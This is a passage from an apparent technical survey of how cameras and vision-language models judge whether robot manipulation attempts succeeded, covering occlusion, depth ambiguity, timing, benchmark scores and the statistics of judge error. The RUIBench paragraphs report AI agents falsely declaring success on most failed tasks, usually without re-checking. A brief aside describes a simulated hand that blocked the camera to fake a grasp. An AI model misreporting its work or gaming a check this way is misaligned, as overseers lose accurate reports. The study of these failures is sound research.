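# Occlusion, viewpoint and timing errors in visual judgments of physical task success

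## How a robot's success is judged and where the evidence gets lost

Success detection is the part of robotics concerned with deciding whether a robot did what it was trying to do. The typical setup is an arm on a tabletop with a gripper that has two parallel fingers. A wrist camera is mounted on the arm near the gripper and moves with it, while an external camera stands in the room and views the whole table. A person gives an instruction, such as "put the carrot in the bowl", and a policy, the program or trained model that chooses the arm's movements, tries to carry it out. An attempt is one try, from the instruction to the end of the recording. The judge is whatever then decides whether the attempt succeeded or failed.

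A person standing beside the table could look into the bowl, but robots make thousands of attempts, so researchers now use models to judge success. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) describes four uses for these judgments. They can determine whether the robot tries again or moves on to the next step. They can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a policy improves by doing more of whatever scored well. They can also be used to choose recordings for a training set and to rank policies by how often each one succeeds.

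Wrong verdicts hurt all of these. A robot that moves on too early can carry an empty bowl to the next step. Bedi (2026) points out in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* that a failed attempt labeled "success" enters the training set as an example to imitate. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained policies on three simulated tasks and found that more accurate rewards gave better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

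*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods for judging a robot's success and sorts them by where the judgment comes from: people, hand-written rules, trained models, or signals inside the policy, such as its uncertainty. People come closest to what the instruction meant, but their time is expensive. Rules are easy to apply when the facts they test are available. A simulator already stores the position of every object, so a hand-written success checker can read it directly. On a real table no such record exists, so the judgment has to be based on sensors, usually cameras.

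*Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) established the present way of judging a robot's success with a vision-language model (VLM), a model that takes images and text and answers in text. Du and colleagues turned success detection into a yes/no question about a short clip, such as "Did the robot successfully insert the medium gear?" They further trained Flamingo, a general-purpose VLM, on recordings of a robot arm inserting and removing gears, in which people had marked the frames where the task was done. Each clip held eight frames, one second apart. An attempt counted as a success if the model answered "no" for the first clip and "yes" for the last. On recordings like its training data, the model scored 94–96% for insertion and 82–87% for removal. That was good enough to be of some use, since policies that learned only from the recordings it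 classified as successes succeeded in 55–75% of their attempts.

Later judges work similarly. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) describes an open model that takes the instruction, ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other camera, and returns a probability of success.

Some verdicts are hard because the goal is vague. If the carrot rests half on the rim, people may disagree about whether that counts as success, and a better camera will not settle the disagreement. Errors of evidence are a separate problem, in which everyone agrees on what success would be but the judge still gets the verdict wrong.

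### Scoring a judge

A judge can mistake a failed attempt for a success, which is a false success, or a successful attempt for a failure, which is a false failure. The literature also uses other, conflicting names for these errors. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, call a false success a "phantom success" and a false failure a "silent failure", while Bedi uses "silent failure" for a false success.

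Plain accuracy is a poor score when one outcome is much more common than the other. If 90 of 100 attempts succeed, a judge that always answers "success" is right 90% of the time without detecting any of the failures. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of successes judged correctly with the share of failures judged correctly. The judge that always answers "success" then gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.50, the same as guessing. The best of the thirteen judges in *FailBench* averaged 0.77.

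Many judges return a score instead of a verdict, so someone has to choose a cut-off. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate successes from failures without using a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly picked success gets a higher score than a randomly picked failure, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.50. A judge can rank attempts fairly well and still have low balanced accuracy if the cut-off is in the wrong place. This happened to Robometer-4B in Chen's tests on 459 attempts from eight settings outside RoboJev's robot training data, where it had an AUROC of 0.818 but a balanced accuracy of only 59.8% with the cut-off at 0.5.

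### The error floor

The judge must determine what happened to the carrot, including where it was, what touched it and where it came to rest, using only images taken from certain places at certain moments. We call everything the judge receives the observation, *o*. If a successful attempt and a failed attempt produce exactly the same observation, no judge can tell them apart. If the judge gives both the same verdict, it is wrong about one of them, and tossing a coin does no better on average.

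This puts a floor under the error rate:

lowest possible error = Σₒ min( P(*o*, success), P(*o*, failure) )

Here P(*o*, success) is the share of all attempts that both succeed and produce observation *o*. For each observation, the best possible judge gives the verdict that is right more often and is wrong in the remaining cases. Adding up those errors over all observations gives the floor, which statisticians call the Bayes error. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, write it in an equivalent form, as the average over observations of the smaller of the two outcome probabilities.

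Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts to put the carrot in the bowl, and 60 succeed. The judge gets one final image of each attempt from the external camera. In 20 of these images, the gripper has stopped over the bowl and hides it, and those 20 images all look alike.

| Final image | Successes | Failures | Best verdict | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot visible in the bowl | 48 | 0 | success | 0 |
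| Carrot visible on the table | 0 | 32 | failure | 0 |
| Gripper covers the bowl | 12 | 8 | success | 8 |

Even a judge that reads the images perfectly would have an error rate of at least 8%. All eight errors are false successes, so the judge reports 68 successes when there were 60. A better policy that succeeds 65 times and pulls its arm back before the last image is correctly scored at 65, so it ranks below the policy that succeeded only 60 times but whose gripper blocked the view.

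The usual scores only partly reveal this. The judge's balanced accuracy is (60/60 + 32/40)/2 = 0.90. If it answered "failure" for every covered bowl instead, it would make twelve errors, all false failures, and its balanced accuracy would still be 0.90. The AUROC of 0.98 overstates how good the judge is, because the judge can rank every success-failure pair except those in which the gripper covers the bowl both times.

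Now add the wrist camera. Say it shows something orange below the gripper in ten of the twelve covered successes, and also in one of the eight covered failures, where the fingers still hold the carrot above the bowl. The covered group splits into one part with ten successes and one failure and another with two successes and seven failures. The best verdicts now cost 1 + 2 = 3 errors, and the floor drops from 8% to 3%. An extra view can split a group of look-alike attempts but can never merge two groups, so it never raises the floor. (A real model may still do worse with more images, because it has more to misread.)

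Success can also be judged from observations other than images. Bedi simulated attempts that the robot's own check had passed as successes and tested which sensors could identify the false ones. In peg insertion, a detector using proprioception, the robot's readings of its own joints, caught 65% of the false successes, while one using three measurements from the final camera image caught 94%. The gap would probably be wider on a real robot, because the joint readings differed by about one part in a thousand and the simulator had no sensor noise.

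Nobody can fill in the carrot table for a real robot, since no two real images are identical. Ishida and colleagues estimate the floor without the table by asking many people to label each case, taking the share who gave the minority answer, and averaging those shares. Their guarantees require the labellers' errors to average out to zero, which is a shaky assumption for camera images. If a carrot behind the bowl looks like a carrot in the bowl, every labeller gives the same wrong answer, so the minority share is zero and the estimate comes out too low.

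A judge can also decline to answer. One person labelled 200 clips from public robot datasets for Chen and found no clear outcome in 65. Chen left those clips out of the accuracy figures and argues that a detector should not give a confident label to an event that nobody can see. A judge that must answer "success" or "failure" will label such clips anyway, and those labels may look the same as its labels for clear clips.

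### Four sources of error

A success and a failure can look the same when something blocks the line of sight, when the camera image loses depth, or when the decisive moment falls outside the captured frames. A judge can also misread an image that contains enough evidence to judge the outcome.

**Blocked line of sight.** A gripper putting a carrot in a bowl has to move to the bowl, so it tends to block the view at the moment that matters. The carrot may be in the bowl, stuck between the fingers, or on the table behind them. This is called self-occlusion when the robot's own gripper, hand or arm blocks the view. Chen notes that a hidden object or target is common in videos from the wrist camera, which is the camera closest to the gripper. Occlusion can also lead training to reward the wrong behavior. In a well-known case from 2017, a simulated robot hand trained on human judgments placed itself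 between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

Even when nothing blocks the view of the carrot, a camera image can fail to show whether it is in the bowl. The camera records the direction light comes from but not how far it has traveled, so every point along a line from the lens lands on the same pixel. From directly above, a carrot held ten centimeters over the bowl by the gripper covers much the same part of the image as a carrot inside it. The held carrot looks slightly larger, but that helps only if the judge knows the carrot's actual size. From a low camera at the side, distance along the table is hard to judge, and a carrot sticking up from behind the bowl can look as if it is sticking up out of it.

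A judge can miss the event that decides whether an attempt succeeded if it happens between frames or after the recording stops. A carrot can land in the bowl, bounce out and roll behind the toaster, or the gripper can tip the bowl on its way out after the recording has ended. Ten evenly spaced frames from a 30-second attempt are more than three seconds apart, and a bounce takes less than one. Even a sharp final frame may not show the outcome. In *RUIBench* (2026), a study of how AI agents operate robots, a GPT-6 Astra judge received only the last images from each camera. It confirmed more than 95% of the true completions on the 23 tasks where it could recognize success from those images. On six other tasks, including playing a tune and identifying an acid, the images hardly show the outcome, and the judge rejected many successful attempts. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu,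 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's success detection now uses raw video instead of snapshots so that it can catch spills, slips and misalignments during the attempt.

**Misreading** occurs when the evidence reaches the judge but the judge gets it wrong. For example, the carrot lies in plain view on a napkin beside the bowl, and the judge answers "success". Du and colleagues' gear experiments include a clear case. They compared their VLM with small networks, each built for a single gear task, and then switched from the camera at the front of the basket to one at the back. For inserting the large gear, the specialized network's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 50.9%, about the same as guessing. The VLM scored 89.7% on the same back-camera recordings, so they did show whether the gear was in, but the specialized network could not use that evidence.

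Navasardyan and colleagues found that a much stronger judge, Gemini 3 Flash, misread some recordings. They had the model mark the region of the image that would settle the outcome, cropped recordings from fixed cameras to that region, and had the same model judge the cropped versions. Although cropping adds no information, balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797, with 223 wrong verdicts corrected and 160 correct ones made wrong. The gain is modest and doesn't show how many of the remaining errors a better reader of the recordings could fix.

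Of the four, misreading is the only one that a better model can fix using the same images. In practice, misreading can be hard to separate from a blocked view, because a hidden carrot can leave visible traces. The fingers may have closed all the way, which they could not do around a carrot, or the inside of the bowl may show an orange reflection. A better model may use such traces to distinguish images that today's judge cannot tell apart, in which case what looked like a blocked view was partly a misreading. Where no trace reaches the camera, more training can only teach the model to guess the more common outcome. In the carrot table that guess is "success", because 12 of the 20 covered attempts worked. With a clumsier policy, most covered attempts would fail, and a judge that still guessed "success" would be wrong about most of them.

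## How often current judges are wrong

The best judge in FailBench, a benchmark that Navasardyan and colleagues published in September 2026, was wrong about roughly one attempt in four. Its balanced accuracy was 0.77, averaged over recordings from many laboratories. Developers had usually tested a judge on a single dataset, with one kind of robot, one camera arrangement and one way of producing failures. A judge can do well on such a test by learning patterns specific to that dataset.

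FailBench contains 2,197 attempts from fourteen public datasets, twelve from real robots and two from simulators. Of these attempts, 1,176 failed. About three quarters of the failures happened while a policy or a person steering the robot remotely was trying to do the task. In most of the others, someone staged a mistake or altered the data from a successful attempt.

The team kept the outcome labels that came with each dataset, so the meaning of "failure" varies somewhat. In RH20T, a large collection of remotely steered attempts, the operator rated each attempt from 0 to 9, and the team counted 0 and 1 as failures. In the simulated datasets, a success checker supplied the label. In BotFails, which covers kitchen tasks, the team counted an attempt as a failure if any frame carried an anomaly label, so an attempt could count as a failure even if the robot slipped, recovered and finished the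 job. The team also left out in-between categories such as "suboptimal" and "partial progress", inspected about a quarter of the benchmark by hand, and replaced any attempt whose label looked wrong or ambiguous. Robots do produce borderline attempts in everyday use, so 0.77 may overstate how well the judges would do there.

Thirteen judges took the test. Six were general-purpose VLMs, two were models trained for robot work in general, and five were specialised failure detectors. Each received the instruction and the video, or 32 evenly spaced frames if it could not take video. (Two of the datasets offer only a first and a last frame.) The scores varied a great deal from one dataset to the next:

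| Dataset | Kind of task | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma-4-31B | Average of 13 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFAC | staged grasping and placement errors | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| PhAIL | moving items between bins | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| ArmnetBench | tabletop tasks on low-cost arms | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| RH20T | a wide range of manipulation skills | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| REASSEMBLE | assembling and removing parts | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

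Gemini 3 Flash had the best average score. It scored 22 points higher than Gemma-4-31B on PhAIL but 11 points lower on RH20T. PhAIL supplied only 13 successes, so misjudging one of them changes a model's score on PhAIL by almost four points.

### Motion, contact and the lean towards "success"

REASSEMBLE was the hardest of the real datasets, and no judge scored above 0.60 on it. A person steers an arm through short actions on a standard assembly board, such as aligning, twisting or releasing a part, and the judge sees each action from two external cameras and a wrist camera. With only 124 clips, the best score has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so it is barely distinguishable from guessing.

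Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that judges do well when the outcome shows in an object's motion and do little better than chance when it depends on contact. A carrot moved to the wrong plate is easy to see, but a peg that stops a millimetre short of its seat looks almost like one that is fully inserted, and the difference may cover a few dozen pixels.

The low assembly scores were measured, but the evidence that contact causes them is weaker. Nobody sorted the benchmark's attempts by whether motion or contact decided the outcome. That distinction comes from looking through a small share of the errors, mostly Gemma-4-31B's, without a fixed protocol. The team also suggests that the assembly clips may be hard because they require knowledge of that particular board or because the parts are small. Contact is a plausible cause, but the scores alone can't separate it from the others.

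In the same informal inspection, judges leaned towards "success" when the evidence was ambiguous. Gemma-4-31B, which writes out its reasoning, often identified the doubtful point and then passed the attempt anyway. When a robot left a toy at the mouth of a drawer, the model's reasoning included the question of whether the toy was inside but no answer, and it returned "success". It also described evidence that wasn't there, such as an apple in an empty bowl.

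The team found that Gemma-4-31B's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters before a wrong answer and 1,464 before a right one. It is therefore unlikely that the errors came simply from too little reasoning. More reasoning might still help, because attempts that are hard to judge could easily cause both longer reasoning and more errors.

A better test is to give the same model different amounts of reasoning. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), a study of common sense in robot policies, did this while asking judges to name the specific outcome of each attempt. Gemini 3.1 averaged 51.2% at its low reasoning setting and 47.9% at its high one. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google model for robot work, also did no better with more reasoning, scoring 51.6% at low and 51.2% at high.

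Some judges instead report failure too often. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 classified most successful attempts as grasping failures. In FailBench, two of the specialised detectors labelled almost everything a failure.

### Why specialised detectors did poorly

All five specialised detectors scored below the general-purpose models they were trained from. This comparison covers all the datasets that include both outcomes and uses the same prompts and images for both models, so it is much firmer evidence than the inspection of Gemma's reasoning. ViFailback-8B had the largest gap, at 0.587 against 0.675 for its base model. Guardian had the smallest, at 0.627 against 0.629, but two of the datasets came from Guardian's own developers. Without those two, Guardian scores 0.596 and its base model scores 0.639.

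The failure detector RoboFAC-7B scored 80.6% accuracy on its developers' test, but 79.7% of the attempts in that test were failures, so a judge that always answers "failure" would have done almost as well. FailBench uses 30 failures and 30 successes from the same dataset. RoboFAC-7B identified all 30 failures but also called 28 of the 30 successes failures, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.53.

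### Cropping to the decisive region

FailBench's cropping experiment gives some idea of how many of a judge's errors are misreadings. A localiser receives the instruction and four frames spread over the attempt, then draws one rectangle around the region that should show whether the attempt succeeded. It isn't given the outcome, so the rectangle can't reveal it. The experiment then crops the recording from each fixed camera to that rectangle, but leaves footage from wrist cameras and other moving cameras whole. The judge assesses the cropped recording with the same prompt and number of frames as before. In the main version, Gemini 3 Flash was both the localiser and the judge.

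The average gain was about 2.3 points, but results varied widely between datasets. Balanced accuracy rose by 10.7 points on SimplerEnv, a set of simulated scenes in which the decisive object is small, and by 7 points on RoboArena, which collects policy tests from several laboratories. It fell by 4.5 points on PhAIL, by 4 on a set of altered household recordings, and by 2 on the other simulated dataset. On REFLECT, which contains only failures, the judge caught 15 of 30 after cropping, down from 17. In half of the failures among the altered household recordings, the robot handled the wrong object, and a tight crop may remove the correct one.

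When cropping corrects a verdict, it doesn't always mean the judge had misread the full image, because some verdicts would change on a second run anyway. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.60 on the full RH20T recordings in the main comparison and 0.655 in the cropping experiment's baseline, which used more repeatable settings. That difference is larger than the 4.6 points cropping added on RH20T. The overall gain from cropping is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.0015).

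Cropping seems to help by removing distractions, since magnifying the details did not help. With Gemma-4-31B as the judge and Gemini 3 Flash drawing the rectangles, cropping raised the average from 0.768 to 0.787. Blacking out everything outside the rectangle did nearly as well, at 0.784, while enlarging the crop to the original image size gave only 0.774.

On the assembly clips, cropping raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.567 to 0.591. The highest score was 0.652, for Gemma-4-31B with the surroundings blacked out. That is still poor, and it doesn't show whether the images lack evidence of contact or the models fail to detect it. One way to find out would be to have people judge the same clips from the images alone.

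Combining judges helped little. A majority vote of the three best scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best one alone. On assembly, the vote scored only 0.55. Any two of these judges mostly erred on different attempts. Both were wrong on less than a third of the attempts that at least one got wrong. Their mistakes still overlapped more than they would have if they were independent, in which case the vote would have scored about 0.82. Where several judges were wrong, the images may lack the necessary evidence, or the models may misread them in the same way.

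### Newer models

FailBench's general-purpose judges included GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, which are no longer the strongest models available. In October 2026 Chen compared four newer models with RoboJev, a specialised judge that Chen had trained on 52,598 recordings, starting from the general model JEV-27B-VL.

The comparison has three parts. The first uses the SO-101, a low-cost arm that also appears in RoboJev's training data. The second uses eight combinations of laboratory, robot and camera view that do not appear in RoboJev's robot training data. The third uses public videos from hobbyists and researchers, limited to those with a clear outcome.

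| Judge | SO-101 arm, 268 attempts (balanced accuracy) | Unseen laboratories, 459 attempts (balanced accuracy) | Clear community videos, 135 attempts (plain accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 0.952 | 0.782 | 93.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.933 | 0.778 | 92.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.928 | 0.791 | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.919 | 0.739 | 94.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.925 | 0.744 | 92.6% |

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 0.963 on 80 of the SO-101 attempts, and RoboJev scored 0.925, although it had not trained on the two tasks they came from. The differences on the community videos amount to one or two attempts. Every judge in the table scored at least 13 points lower on unseen laboratories.

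RoboJev's specialised training helped only on the familiar robot, the SO-101. JEV-27B-VL, given the same images, scored 0.881 on the SO-101 and 0.794 on unseen laboratories. RoboJev scored seven points higher on the SO-101 and about one point lower on the unseen laboratories, and the one-point gap could be due to chance. This agrees with FailBench's results for specialised detectors. RoboJev's probabilities also became less reliable in the unseen laboratories, where they were often lower than the share of attempts that succeeded. With the cut-off fixed at 0.5, such a judge will tend to reject successful attempts.

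The increase from 0.77 to 0.93 does not establish progress, because the two studies have no judge in common and the judges saw different things. The newer general models received four frames, RoboJev received more, and many of FailBench's judges received whole videos. The averages are also calculated differently. FailBench gives each dataset equal weight, while Chen pools the attempts, so one of the eight unseen settings supplies 218 of the 459. Wan and colleagues note more generally that a judge's agreement rate holds only for the kind of attempts on which it was measured.

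Both studies drew on two of the same datasets, and the results show how much the choice of attempts matters. On ArmnetBench, the source of Chen's SO-101 attempts, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.71 in FailBench and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.933 in Chen's test. On real-robot clips from the Robometer project, Gemini 3 Flash did better than the newer models. It scored 0.83 on the 120 clips in FailBench, while Chen's four newer general models scored between 0.74 and 0.79 on a larger selection.

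Part of the ArmnetBench gap may come from the policies. Chen's attempts come from seven policies, but FailBench kept only those of π0.5, the most successful of them, and a good policy may fail in less obvious ways. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, showed this effect with a simulated arm that puts a cube in a tray. They trained the policy on the simulator's correct labels and kept the judge, Qwen3.8-27B, fixed. Training raised the policy's success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. Among attempts that ended with the gripper still holding the cube over the tray, the judge passed 31.1% of the untrained policy's and 50.0% of the trained policy's. A larger share of the trained policy's failures of this kind had the cube below the tray's rim, where the camera could not see the gap underneath. Because the trained policy failed this way far less often, these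 false successes still fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of all attempts.

*RUIBench*, a November test of newer models, also found a lean towards "success". AI agents controlled simulated robots and decided for themselves when a task was done. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, declared success in 82.1% of its failed attempts, and Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, did so in 70.9%. On 23 of the tasks, a fresh judge then looked at the final images the agents had already received. It caught 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. An agent had already misjudged each of these failures, so they may be harder to spot than average.

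For Codex, the fresh judge used the same underlying model as the agent. So when the agent wrongly declared success, it already had images in which its own model could usually recognise the failure. It made 92.1% of its claims without looking at the scene again.

Questions finer than success or failure remain difficult. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July, assigned video frames to the correct fifth of a task's progress 57.4% of the time. For success or failure, *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a November survey of AI-written programs for robots, still cites FailBench's 0.77 as a reference point.

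### What the errors do to a success rate

A judge's errors distort the success rate that a laboratory reports for its policy. Let *s* be the true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) the share of successes that the judge recognises, and TNR (the true negative rate) the share of failures it recognises. Then:

measured success rate = *s* × TPR + (1 − *s*) × (1 − TNR)

A hypothetical judge with a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.65 has a balanced accuracy of 0.775, close to that of FailBench's best judge. If a policy succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, this judge passes 18 of the 20 successes and 28 of the 80 failures. The estimated success rate is then 46%, more than twice the true rate, and 61% of the attempts it passes are failures. A laboratory that used this judge to select training recordings would therefore select more failures than successes.

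The same judge does much less damage to a good policy, as these further illustrative cases show:

| True success rate | TPR | TNR | Measured success rate | Share of reported successes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.65 | 46% | 61% |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.65 | 62.5% | 28% |
| 80% | 0.90 | 0.65 | 79% | 9% |
| 20% | 0.65 | 0.90 | 21% | 38% |

At a true success rate of 80%, the few false successes and the false failures nearly cancel out. The last row swaps the two error rates, which leaves balanced accuracy unchanged. This stricter judge measures the weak policy's success rate almost correctly, but only because its errors happen to balance, and it marks 35% of the successful attempts as failures. A laboratory therefore can't determine from balanced accuracy alone how far off its measured success rate will be.

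Judge errors also distort comparisons between policies. With a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.65, every real difference shrinks to 55% of its size (0.90 + 0.65 − 1), so an improvement of 20 points looks like 11. The order of the policies is guaranteed to stay correct only if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. Suppose another policy succeeds 30% of the time and fails in more obvious ways, so the judge recognises 80% of its failures. Its measured rate is 41%, which is below the 46% measured for the policy that succeeds 20% of the time.

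A laboratory that knows the two error rates can undo the distortion by solving the formula for *s*:

*s* = (measured success rate − (1 − TNR)) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

In the first example this gives (0.46 − 0.35) / 0.55 = 0.20, the true rate. To learn the error rates, someone has to check a sample of the verdicts against reliable labels, using attempts by the same policy on the same task with the same cameras. Rates from another dataset are a poor substitute, because Gemini 3 Flash ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 even within FailBench. The sample also goes out of date as the policy improves. In the cube experiment, the judge's TNR on attempts that ended with the cube still in the gripper was 0.69 for the untrained policy and 0.50 for the trained one, although the judge had not changed.

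## When the gripper hides the object

A gripper usually hides more than its own width. A finger in front of a camera blocks a wedge of space that widens with distance, like the shadow behind an object close to a lamp. If a finger of width *w* is at distance *d*₁ from the camera, similar triangles give the width of the strip it hides at a greater distance *d*₂:

hidden width = *w* × *d*₂ / *d*₁

| Camera | Finger width | Distance to finger | Distance to object | Hidden strip |
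|---|---|---|---|---|
| External | 2 cm | 50 cm | 55 cm | 2.2 cm |
| Wrist | 2 cm | 10 cm | 15 cm | 3.0 cm |

If a piece of carrot 2.5 cm across were centred behind the finger, 3 mm of its width would be visible from the external camera and none from the wrist camera. The wrist camera gives a closer view, but because it is closer, each finger hides more of what is behind it.

Moving the external camera back hardly helps, because even from two metres the finger would still hide 2.05 cm. Moving it sideways works better. A sideways shift of *s* moves the hidden strip by *s* × (*d*₂ − *d*₁)/*d*₁ in the opposite direction, so exposing everything the finger was hiding takes a shift of 22 cm for the external camera and 6 cm for the wrist camera. Neither shift exposes the patch where the fingertip presses against the object, because there is no gap to look through.

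Hands with several fingers hide more of the object. Four fingers side by side, each 2 cm wide with gaps of half a centimetre, would hide strips of the object 2.2 cm wide from the external camera, with visible slits of about 5.5 mm between them. A thumb or palm behind the object also blocks other views.

### What each camera loses during a pick and place

If the robot is again putting a carrot in a bowl, the closing fingers hide the contact surfaces from both cameras, and the judge has to infer the grip from the part of the carrot that still shows. With a two-finger gripper, how much shows depends on the gripper's rotation. A camera pointed across the closing direction can show the carrot in the gap between the fingers. After the wrist makes a quarter turn, the same camera points along the closing direction, and the nearer finger covers the carrot.

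An object behind the fingers can also look as if it is between them. One FailBench recording shows a robot arm that was supposed to put grapes in a box but never closed its jaws. The grapes appear to be held in the first camera's view, but the other two views show them on the table. Navasardyan and colleagues report that the model received all three views and still answered "success". *World Action Agent* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a VLM controlling a robot arm judged that both fingers overlapped the sides of a pudding box, although the side view showed the box offset from them. The VLM closed the gripper on nothing, noticed this in the next image, and used up its remaining turns on similar attempts.

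While the arm carries the carrot, the carrot blocks part of the wrist camera's view. If the carrot is 3 cm thick and 12 cm from the lens, it hides a strip 7.5 cm wide of a bowl 30 cm from the lens. The external camera may still show the bowl, unless the arm has moved between them.

At release, the carrot is under the palm. A camera above the table shows the back of the hand, and the wrist camera may show open fingers with the carrot still between them. The judge can't easily tell where the carrot ended up until the hand has moved away.

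### Checking how far the fingers closed

Even a clear view of the fingers may not show whether they are holding anything. A camera with an image 640 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view covers about 0.9 mm per pixel at a distance of 50 cm. A bank card is about 0.8 mm thick, so gripping one separates the fingers by less than a pixel. If the card doesn't stick out beyond the fingers, the image is practically identical to one of an empty, closed gripper. In the image from a wrist camera with the same resolution and lens, 10 cm away, the gap would be about four pixels wide.

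Robots therefore often use their own reading of the finger opening. If the fingers stop before they meet, something is probably between them. *DISF* (2025), a study of grasp planning, describes a simple version. The robot grasps and lifts the object, sends a second closing command, waits one second and reads the opening. An opening of more than 3 mm counts as a success. If the object slipped out during the lift, the second command lets the fingers close completely.

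The threshold for the gripper's opening has to be higher than any reading an empty gripper produces and lower than the thickness of the thinnest object. Wear and slack in the mechanism raise the lower limit. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (2016), between 6 and 14 robots made about 800,000 grasp attempts over two months, and their grippers wore unevenly. The check used a 1 cm threshold and often missed thin objects, so the robots also dropped whatever they held and compared images of the bin from before and after the drop.

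A few made-up cases show what a threshold can and can't fix:

| What the gripper holds | Finger opening | Verdict at 10 mm | Verdict at 3 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 mm | failure | failure |
| The right pen | 8 mm | false failure | success |
| The right bank card | 0.8 mm | false failure | false failure |
| The right cloth, squeezed flat | 2 mm | false failure | false failure |
| The wrong block | 40 mm | false success | false success |
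| The right book, by a corner that will slip | 20 mm | false success | false success |

Lowering the threshold corrects the result for the pen, but not for the last two rows. The gripper's opening measures thickness at the point of contact, so it doesn't show which object the robot has picked up or how securely. Two boxes pinched together would also pass. The judge's instructions in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* therefore distinguish contact with the wrong object from contact with the right one, and have the judge identify what the gripper is holding in each frame.

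A robot can hold the right object firmly but in the wrong way. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which a robot hangs a hat on a rack. The robot must hold the hat without blocking the opening that goes over the rack's branch. A reading from the gripper's fingers would be the same whether or not the grip covered the opening.

The check must at least use the measured gripper opening. A rule that uses the commanded value, as a simulator rule can, shows only that the robot tried to close its gripper.

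Other joint readings can add information. Bedi's simulated robots used a simple check based on proprioception, and in a task where one arm hands a cube to the other, 238 of the 500 attempts that passed had failed. (Bedi disturbed the scenes to cause failures, so this isn't an ordinary error rate.) A detector trained on the speeds of the arm joints caught 97% of those false successes, almost as many as the 99% caught from the final camera image. The failures had changed the load on the arm, which affected its motion. As with Bedi's peg insertions, the differences were tiny, and noise in real sensors would probably hide them.

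Several recent systems combine the finger reading with images. *Real2Gym* (2026) instructs its agent to check both the camera images and the gripper state before lifting, because a closed gripper may be empty. In *Show-Harness* (2026), the agent must keep trying to grasp until the finger width and the images both show a real hold, and it must wait if the width is still changing. *ARC* (2026) counts an object as held only if it is visibly between the closed fingers or clearly hanging from them. This rule should reduce false successes, but it will reject a good grasp whenever the gripper completely hides the object.

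### How much occlusion hurts the verdict

There are few direct measurements of how hiding the object affects judgments of grasp success. A clean experiment would film the same grasps from views that hide different amounts of the object and compare the same judge's errors across them. The available experiments come close, but each either changes something else too or leaves out the hard views.

The largest effect comes from robots picking items out of densely packed warehouse bins. In *Learning to Grasp in Clutter with Interactive Visual Failure Prediction*, Murray, Gupta and Cakmak used a mobile robot with a fisheye camera on its wrist. Twelve people steered it through 2,143 picks, and the team trained a classifier on 975 successes and 961 failures, keeping ten of the 42 objects out of training. From passive images of the grasp, the classifier was right 46% of the time on familiar objects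 and 41% on new ones, too low to be useful. When the robot lifted and pulled the object for two seconds before the classifier judged the grasp, accuracy rose to 94% and 90%.

Occlusion probably accounts for only part of that gap. Pulling the object brings hidden parts into view, but it also shows whether the object moves with the gripper, which no still image can show. The labels also favour the second method, because people classified each grasp after watching footage of the same lift and pull. The experiment is still strong evidence against judging a grasp in a packed bin from one passive view.

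In *Generating Future Observations to Estimate Grasp Success in Cluttered Environments*, Gomes, Mou and colleagues (2024) had a robot make 24,364 grasps in a bin of plastic objects. They trained a network to predict whether a grasp would succeed from an image taken just before the fingers closed. It reached 89.7% accuracy after the team removed images with a wrist angle within 0.75 radians (43 degrees) of zero, in which the gripper hid much of the object. The team gives no accuracy for the removed images or for the full set, so the result only shows how well the network predicts success when the view is fairly clear. The success labels came from the gripper's own feedback, which may also contain errors.

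In *Learning to Place Objects onto Flat Surfaces in Upright Orientations* (2020), adding a simulated gripper to the scene lowered a placing method's success rate by 7.8 percentage points, to 90.3%. The gripper sometimes blocked one of the cameras almost entirely, but it also changed the contact forces on the object. The drop is also in the robot's success at the task, so it is weak evidence of how often a judge would be wrong.

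Evidence on multi-finger hands is thinner still. FailBench contains none, since all its robots use parallel jaws. *When Does Touch Matter?* (2026) tested a multi-finger hand grasping objects in clutter. The version that used vision and joint readings succeeded in 14 of 25 attempts, ranging from one to four out of five across scenes. On small, heavily hidden objects, the cameras captured too few points to show whether the fingers supported the object, and a bad grasp often became apparent only when the lift failed. A version with touch sensing could detect weak contact before lifting. These results are again for a policy, and nobody scored a separate judge on the same images.

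### Can a vision-language model tell whether an object is held?

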